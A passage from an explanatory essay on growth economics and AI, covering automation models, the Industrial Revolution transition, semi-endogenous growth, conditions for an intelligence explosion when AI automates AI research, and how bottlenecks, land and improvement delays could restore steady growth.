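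Inventing new tasks for people might delay such a switch, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that this could prevent it. People have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of those abilities could also do any new task invented for people.

In the second simulation, other technology also improves by 2 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues set automation to the exact pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years, and then stop it. Growth accelerates for the whole 150 years, which shows that a stable capital share is compatible with accelerating growth. They call the required pace of automation a knife-edge condition, so the simulation is unlikely to describe a real economy.

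The third simulation, from the last section, alternates between two 30-year regimes. In the first, automation again reaches a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which tends to raise both growth and capital's share. In the second, there is no new automation. Other technology improves by 0.4 percent a year throughout, which makes automated goods cheaper and so tends to lower capital's share. Because automation stops abruptly, its contribution to growth disappears immediately, producing the jump in the growth rate that the robot model lacks.

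The pace of automation is an assumption in all three simulations, and the third also takes the date of each regime change as given. The date of the switch to the AK model instead depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, although the economist still chooses the pace of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) removes that choice too, by letting the range of automated tasks expand as data and capital accumulate.

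### From farms to factories

The best-known model that changes regime by itself is about the Industrial Revolution. In *Malthus to Solow*, Hansen and Prescott (1998) describe an economy that can produce the same good in two ways. The traditional way, which they compare to a family farm, needs land, labour and capital. The modern way, comparable to a factory, needs only labour and capital. Productivity grows at a constant rate in both.

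At first everyone uses the traditional method. Whenever productivity rises, population grows until there is less land per person and living standards are back where they were, as Thomas Malthus argued. Wages and the rental price of capital therefore stay constant, and a factory becomes profitable once its productivity satisfies

A_factory > (r/a)^a × (w/(1 − a))^(1−a)

where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. The right side is constant while everyone farms and the left side grows every year, so the economy must eventually start using factories. The summary of the published article, Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, calls the transition inevitable given positive productivity growth, and adds that it involves no change in the economy's structure. In the robot model, rising wages make a machine of fixed cost profitable. Here wages stay the same and the new method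 improves until it can compete.

Other models of the same period, by Robert Lucas and by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, also allow both stagnation and growth. But according to Hansen and Prescott, those models switch between the two only if the economist changes the return on investing in people's skills.

Each period in the 1998 draft lasts 35 years. After the first factory opens, three periods pass before traditional farms use less than 1 percent of labour and capital. The growth rate of output per worker rises in each period and then approaches a constant of about 2 percent a year. As in the robot model, output doesn't jump at the switch, and the acceleration takes generations.

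Hansen and Prescott chose their parameters to match England before 1800 and industrial countries after the Second World War, so their model can be tested only on the path between those periods. That path depends on what they assume about factories. In their calibration, factory productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year even during the centuries when there are no factories, and it is hard to see who would have been improving it then.

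Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, replace this assumption with one they consider closer to the historical record. Growth in factory productivity stays at the slow traditional rate until 1700, reaches half the modern rate in 1825 and the full rate in 1925. In their version, the modern sector takes 150 years to reach 95 percent of output. Growth in output per person averages less than 1 percent a year before 1825 and is near 2 percent by 1900, much as in the leading economies of the time. But they acknowledge that this pattern results mainly from the slow rise in productivity growth they assumed. They also set the initial productivity of factories so that the switch happens in 1700.

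The logic of the switch therefore follows from the model's assumptions, but the date of the switch and much of the acceleration after it are fitted to history. This is a reasonable way to organise known facts about the Industrial Revolution. A switch that has not happened yet has no date to fit, and the economist would have to know the productivity of the unused technology in advance.

Even then, the date of the transition would vary between countries. Parente and Prescott argue that countries with access to the same knowledge industrialised at different times because some restricted which technologies and work practices firms could use. In their model, plausible differences in the resulting efficiency delay the transition by more than two centuries. In the robot economy, a tax that doubled the cost of robots would likewise delay the transition, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 units of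 capital per worker and postponing the crossing by another 35 years.

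## What happens when AI improves AI research?

In all the models above, technology improves at a pace the economist chooses, however rich or automated the economy becomes. The models therefore leave out AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about sudden AI progress. Economists already had an equation for how research produces technology. It gives steady growth while people do the research, but allows explosive growth once software replaces them.

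### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the flow of new ideas increases with more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is less than 1. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, that percentage falls as technology advances.

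Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = c L^λ A^(−β)

This rate is constant only if the growth in researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, that happens when

growth of A = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4 percent more researchers every year, technology improves by 2 percent a year, as in the earlier examples. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow to 1 percent a year after 25 years and keep slowing. If the number instead doubled overnight and then kept growing at 4 percent, progress would jump to 4 percent a year, then gradually return to 2 percent, leaving technology 41 percent above its old path.

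Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which is set outside the model. Any positive values of λ and β lead to balanced growth. When technology gets ahead of the research workforce, finding new ideas becomes harder and progress slows until the workforce catches up.

### When software does the research

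Now suppose AI can do everything that AI researchers do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of what follows. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers produce still better algorithms. If A is the quality of AI software, effective research labour is proportional to it, so kA replaces L:

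dA/dt = c (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = c k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). A 1 percent improvement in software enlarges the workforce, which raises research output by λ percent, but it also makes further progress β percent harder.

If λ is smaller than β, growth fades. If they are equal, growth is constant. If λ is larger, growth speeds up and A becomes infinite in finite time, a Type II explosion in technology. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r = λ/β is what they call the returns to research effort.

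The table shows the three outcomes for software that initially doubles every 4.5 months, with λ = 1.40 and three values of β. "Doubling time" is how long a doubling would take at the current pace.

| Month | Fading (β = 1.79): level | Fading: doubling time | Constant (β = 1.40): level | Explosive (β = 1.01): level | Explosive: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months |
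| 6 | 2.2 | 6.1 months | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 4.0 | 7.7 months | 6.3 | 26 | 1.3 months |
| 15 | 5.2 | 8.6 months | 10 | 380 | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 5.6 | 8.8 months | 12 | 4,100 | 5 days |
| 24 | 9.9 | 11 months | 40 | – | – |

With human researchers, growth settled at a constant rate for any positive λ and β, but with software researchers and a fixed stock of chips, it is constant only if the two exponents are exactly equal. There is no reason why they should be. The research workforce now grows whenever technology does, which removes the force that stabilised growth.

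But near the knife-edge, growth can look constant for a long time. If λ exceeded β by 0.01, progress would be only 23 percent faster after ten years than at the start, and the explosion would come after 54 years. The software would hit some physical limit long before then.

Full automation of research is not enough for an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) answer in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate. They call the case where the acceleration fades "fizzling out".

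Progress continues despite the fading, and balanced growth returns if developers keep adding chips. With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4 percent more chips every year, technology would improve by 4 percent a year, twice the rate that human researchers achieved when their number grew equally fast.

Replacing L with kA is a strong assumption because it treats better AI as more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper therefore models two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets a developer get more research out of the same chips, which is like adding more automated researchers. Greater capability expands the range of research tasks that AI can do.

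### An explosion after 17 months

The last two columns of the table use numbers from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper, which gives r = 1.39. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of 0.154 per month, so software quality becomes infinite after

1/((1.40 − 1.01) × 0.154) = 16.65 months

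Even with fixed exponents, the explosion's date depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means. Because progress speeds up from the start, the first doubling on this path takes only 3.9 months. The explosion comes after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after 11.5 months if software initially grows by 1/4.5 of its level each month.

Li and colleagues say these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinite value as the point where the equation breaks down. The path before that point is more informative. After 15 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues similarly calculate that, with r at its estimated level and no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

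Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With β held at 1.01, those values imply that the explosion would come 7 to 32 months after full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

Historical growth rates are also more useful for predicting whether an explosion would occur than when. On the balanced growth path with human researchers, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce, so we can estimate the ratio from past data. But the date depends on the difference, λ − β. If λ were 0.70 and β were 0.505, r would be the same, but the explosion would take 33 months instead of 17.

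A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers would produce 2.6 times as many ideas, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research among the forces that slow progress. It also gives absurd results for a large, sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting from the present pace, but an exponent estimated from gradual growth in research effort probably doesn't apply to such a jump.

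Li and colleagues also ask what happens if improvements arrive at random times and in separate steps. In their model, this randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but it replaces the single date with a range of possible ones. Uncertainty about the exponents matters more. If λ − β could be any small positive number, an explosion is certain but the expected wait is infinite. The wait is 54 years if the difference is 0.01 and 540 years if it is 0.001, and these very long waits dominate the average. An average date for the singularity would therefore be meaningless in this model, although a median would still exist.

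### When machines do only part of the research

Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research as well as production. In one case, machines gradually take over research tasks, as they did production tasks in the first simulation of the last section. Researchers can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. If the elasticity of substitution is one half and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, effective research labour grows by an extra 2 percent a year. In the example with β = 2 and 4 percent more researchers every year, technology growth would rise from 2 to 3 percent a year and then stay there, so AI would improve research without causing lasting acceleration.

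If machines do all the research, an explosion is possible even if people still produce all the goods. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output goes into more machines, and those machines do more research. Capital then has the role that software had above. Aghion and colleagues assume that doubling capital doubles the ideas produced, so λ is 1 and an explosion requires β to be below 1.

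They also show that research need not be fully automated. In this case, machines do some of the tasks in both production and research:

Y = A^σ K^a L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b S^λ A^(1−β)

Here *a* is the share of production tasks that machines do, b is their share of research tasks and S is a fixed number of human researchers. The exponent σ measures how strongly technology raises output. The economy explodes if

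σ/(1−a) × b/β > 1

This condition comes from following a 1 percent improvement in technology around the loop. The improvement eventually raises the capital stock by σ/(1−a) percent, through the multiplier in Zeira's model. The additional capital increases the flow of new ideas by b times that percentage. Growth speeds up if this increase exceeds the β percent by which further progress has become harder.

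In Aghion and colleagues' numerical example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is also one half. The condition is then that σ exceeds one half. With σ = 1, meaning that technology multiplies the whole production function, the left side of the condition is 2 and output becomes infinite in finite time, although people still do half the tasks in both production and research. Jones notes on his own copy that the last step of the published proof was wrong, and he credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof.

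How much automation this requires depends heavily on β. Aghion and colleagues think innovation is probably getting harder on average, and β could be above 1. In the example with β = 2, σ = 1 and a capital share of one third, the left side is 0.75 even if machines do all the research, so there is no explosion. With a capital share of two thirds, machines would have to do more than two thirds of the research for an explosion to occur.

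The condition above applies when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If it is below one, the tasks that people still do become a bottleneck, and growth explodes only if machines do every task. If the elasticity between research tasks is above one, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Human researchers are then no longer essential, so accumulating capital is enough.

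### Several loops at once

Besides improving software, better AI could design better chips, which could speed up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends semi-endogenous growth to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

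Progress in two technologies can accelerate when each improves the other, even if neither would accelerate alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.8 percent. Because that is less than 1 percent, progress in software alone would fade. Suppose the same is true of chips, but a 1 percent improvement in either technology also raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, the flow in each rises by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates in both.

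The links have to run in both directions. If better chips help software research but better software doesn't help chip research, progress in chips fades, and progress in software eventually does too. In this example, each sector falls short of sustaining itself by 0.2. The links make up for this if their product exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one link is 0.3, the other has to be above about 0.13.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. It finds that companies that share improvements can together pass the threshold for acceleration even if none of them would alone. The paper also points out that this threshold need not correspond to any particular level of AI capability. An AI system could therefore set off an acceleration without being much better than its predecessor.

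Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. The six years don't include the time needed to fully automate software research, which the simulation takes as given. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

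Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates are a research group's opinions, and they draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for the model. The more likely loops are also slower. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

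### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the software loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs held fixed. Their condition for it is a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

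The return to research, r, is λ/β in the simpler model. The other two factors are elasticities, each the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If machines did all the research and better algorithms only increased their number, the product of the two elasticities would be one, and the condition would again be that r exceeds one.

To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. They use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Each year, research staff at leading companies have doubled or tripled, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. They therefore assume that research effort also triples, which makes the return 1.

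Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect the condition, because a change of scale that raises one of the last two factors lowers the other. In a regression across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling either adds about 4.5 points.

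They have almost no evidence for the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would need to be to meet the condition. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

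To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at the time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

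4^(1/16) − 1 = 9 percent per point

The loop would then have a strength of about 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.6, below the 1 needed for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such acceleration has probably not begun yet.

The 9 percent could easily be too high. It rests on employees' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The staff were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point. Research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs computing power for experiments as well.

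A different method also suggests a lower number. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much capability counts relative to their number. Cunningham and colleagues derive a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for the second factor from older studies. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. Even a response of 9 percent per point would require 30 to 60 percent of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on this share but think it is still low.

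But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest one. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. Each early point would then have raised productivity by 6 percent and each recent one by 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

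The threshold is just as uncertain. The table below shows the threshold for the other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Scope of the estimate | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
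| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Comparing 15 with 9 percent therefore shows what companies would need to measure, but it is weak evidence that the threshold has not been reached. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it, though they cite an earlier version of the same paper, so their judgment is not a separate estimate.

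Money could close some of the gap. If more capable AI brings in more revenue, a company can buy more computing power, which makes its AI more capable still. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, this loop adds to the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and all additional money goes into training compute, each ECI point would have to increase the budget by about 6 percent to close the gap. That seems far too much for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Such an increase is much more plausible for a single AI company, since the revenues of these companies have roughly tripled each year. But investors fund most of their spending, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what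 the AI can do.

All of these estimates of the return to research assume balanced growth. Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort gives λ/β only if technology has been growing at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues think past algorithmic progress was steady enough for this, but they don't expect it to remain steady if feedback from AI becomes strong. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency were both tripling each year, and then research effort began to grow tenfold each year while efficiency at first still tripled. The ratio would drop from 1 to 0.48, wrongly suggesting that progress was about to slow when it was about to speed up, although neither λ nor β had changed. Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

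## Do bottlenecks and delays restore steady growth?

The explosive paths in the last section assume that work AI can't speed up doesn't hold back everything else, and that each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Both assumptions are doubtful. Without them, the singularity usually disappears, but growth rarely returns to its old rate. In most of the cases below, growth either settles at a much higher rate or keeps accelerating while remaining finite.

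### Weak links

Suppose an economy needs two equally important tasks, such as writing software and assembling machines, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, output is

Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. Ten units of software raise it to 1.82 and a hundred units to 1.98. If AI makes software, which is half of the economy's work, free and therefore unlimited, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2.

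Machine assembly in this example is what economists call a weak link. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The human tasks that became a bottleneck in Aghion and colleagues' model are also weak links.

Charles Jones, one of those colleagues, has since developed the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks AI may well raise growth but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Someone using a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as a user had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones also points out that growth might have slowed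 without these inventions, so the steady 2 percent doesn't show that they had little effect.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the gain from free tasks. If those tasks account for a share v of costs and the elasticity is e, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − v))^(e/(1 − e))

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
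|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs (roughly all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The elasticity matters a great deal once AI can do most tasks, but nobody has measured it well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation, from the published version of his essay, that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure only with an elasticity of 0.2, which is lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use.

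The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. If the people who used to write software moved to machine assembly and were equally good at it, X₂ would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. If displaced workers doubled the labour available for other human tasks, free cognitive work would raise output by about 48 percent instead of 19. The table therefore describes the first years better than the long run.

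If software improves steadily instead of becoming free all at once, growth jumps and then declines. Suppose software improves by 42 percent a year and machine assembly by 2 percent. Output at first grows by 22 percent a year, the average of the two. But as software gets cheaper, its share of costs falls and its improvement adds less to growth. Growth is 6.8 percent after five years, 2.7 percent after ten and almost exactly 2 percent after twenty. In this case the bottleneck restores steady growth, at the rate of the slower-improving task.

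A weak link in research has a similar effect. If AI made half of all research tasks free, research output would only double. Technology growth would jump and then gradually return to its old rate, as with the earlier one-time doubling of researchers.

But bottlenecks that slow the economy may not slow advances in AI capability. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system.

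### Do the weak links last?

In the two-task example, machine assembly stays slow forever. If machines eventually take over assembly, the bottleneck disappears. To estimate how quickly that might happen, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge which ones machines had taken over by which year. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Without any automation after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth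 that additional capital and labour do not explain.

They call this measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In their model of the future, part of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms therefore automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In one version, machines improve at the historical pace of private business. In another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The results also depend on what happens to the last human tasks.

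| What happens to human tasks | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3% remain forever | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises faster, then falls towards 0.5% |
| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth reaches 2.5% in 2075 and slowly approaches 19% | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
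| Machines take over all of them | Growth eventually explodes | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |

If some tasks remain human forever, steady growth returns, but at a lower rate than today's. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their work at a rate of 0.5 percent. Their examples of tasks that remain human include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

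The middle row depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in research spending eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. Research spending grows as fast as total output, so if output per person grows at rate x and the population at rate n, steady growth requires x = Φ(x + n), or

x = Φn/(1 − Φ)

With a population growing at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, as in the private-business case, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would be 9 percent, and at 1 or more there is no steady rate. Jones and Tonetti's value is so close to 1 that raising the long-run capital share from 36 to 38 percent would make growth explosive instead of steady. Their estimates are much too rough to distinguish between the two cases.

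The slow start is a firmer result. Jones writes on a slide that growth could explode, "but slowly". In the private-business case, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. Even if machines improve as they do in the computer industry, the explosion takes about 40 years, compared with 23 in a one-equation approximation without the weak links.

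This slowness depends on AI automating tasks much as earlier machines did, gradually and with a long tail of difficult ones. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that AI may be more general than earlier machines. The post expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. It is an investor's opinion, but it identifies the main disagreement. Engineers had to automate harvesting and taxi driving separately because a combine harvester can't learn to drive a taxi, but a sufficiently general AI might learn many jobs at once.

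Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks fits this view. In the earlier simulation, growth was a steady 2 percent and human tasks halved every 69 years. If each later halving took half as long as the one before, growth would be 4 percent after 69 years and 8 percent after 104, and the last human task would disappear after 138. Growth would become infinite at that moment if the economy built machines fast enough, even though tasks were poor substitutes for one another throughout.

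*Data-Driven Automation* describes a mechanism that could speed up automation in this way. Performing a task produces data that machines can use to get better at it. With a fixed stock of capital, automation still becomes very slow, because firms profit more from using their limited computing power elsewhere and leaving the remaining tasks to people. The share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to one over the time elapsed, going from 10 to 1 percent would take nine times as long as reaching 10 percent.

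The result reverses if the economy can also accumulate capital. More data makes machines more productive, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more data. Output becomes infinite in finite time even if tasks are poor substitutes and data has steeply diminishing returns. The case with fixed capital may still describe the early years, when shortages prevent companies from adding computing power quickly. Automation could also be uneven during that time. For example, data that is especially useful within software can draw scarce capital there and delay automation in the rest of the economy.

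But the paper assumes that machines can learn every task from enough data, and that production needs nothing besides machines and people.

### A fixed supply of land

AI cannot produce more land, which may be essential even if people are not. In Trammell and Korinek's case with a 5 percent share for land, growth settled at about 27 percent a year instead of exploding. But an economy limited by land would look explosive for generations. The table compares total output growth in that economy and in the AK economy, which needs only machines. Technology improves by 1.33 percent a year in both.

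| Years after full automation | Growth with land | Growth without land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 100 | 15% | 27% |
| 150 | 20% | 55% |
| Long run | 27% | no limit |

After 25 years, the two growth rates differ by less than one percentage point. Land noticeably slows growth only once the economy has accumulated so much capital that land is scarce by comparison.

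The 27 percent figure depends on an elasticity of exactly one between land and capital, which keeps land's share of income at 5 percent. If the elasticity is lower, land's share rises as land becomes scarcer relative to capital, and land becomes a weak link. The formula for free tasks then gives a ceiling on output. If everything except land became free, output would rise 20-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, but only 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. After that, output could grow only as fast as technology increased what each hectare could produce.

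Land would then restore steady growth in a much stronger sense, possibly at a rate below today's. But a 20-fold increase would take 150 years at 2 percent a year, so an economy could grow extremely fast for decades before it reached this limit. The limit also applies to output, not necessarily to AI capabilities. Land might restrict the number of data centres, but it would not obviously restrict how much AI software could improve on existing chips.

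### The time each round takes

The equations for AI research in the last section let an improvement affect the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord compares this with the feedback from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI improvement may take months or years.

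If every round of improvement takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability level. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If the same feedback were continuous, capability would reach infinity in finite time. With separate rounds, it is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds have finished and each adds a finite amount.

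Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time, so generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take twice as long as the first. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the total time is finite and capability rises without limit over the rounds. Adding the same amount of capability each round is enough to meet the second condition.

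Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computing speed has been doubling every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The third doubling takes half a year, the fourth a quarter, and speed becomes infinite after

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before. From then on, each doubling takes three months, however fast the researchers think.

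| Year | Old trend | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

Steady growth returns, but speed now increases 16-fold each year instead of 1.4-fold. The minimum doubling time determines the new rate. If it were six months, speed would increase fourfold each year, and if it were one month, about 4,000-fold.

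Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum delay between improvements. Improving the software tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts advance too.

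But a minimum round length restores steady growth only if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. Ord considers this quite plausible. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor increased as AI became more capable, growth would keep accelerating even though the rounds no longer got shorter.

Li and colleagues study a model where growth does keep accelerating. They take the equation for automated research from the last section and assume that better software joins the research workforce only after a delay D:

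dA/dt = c (kA(t − D))^λ A(t)^(1−β)

Any fixed delay, however short, provably prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. With a delay of three months, the quality of the software doing research over the next three months is already determined and finite, so it can produce only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period.

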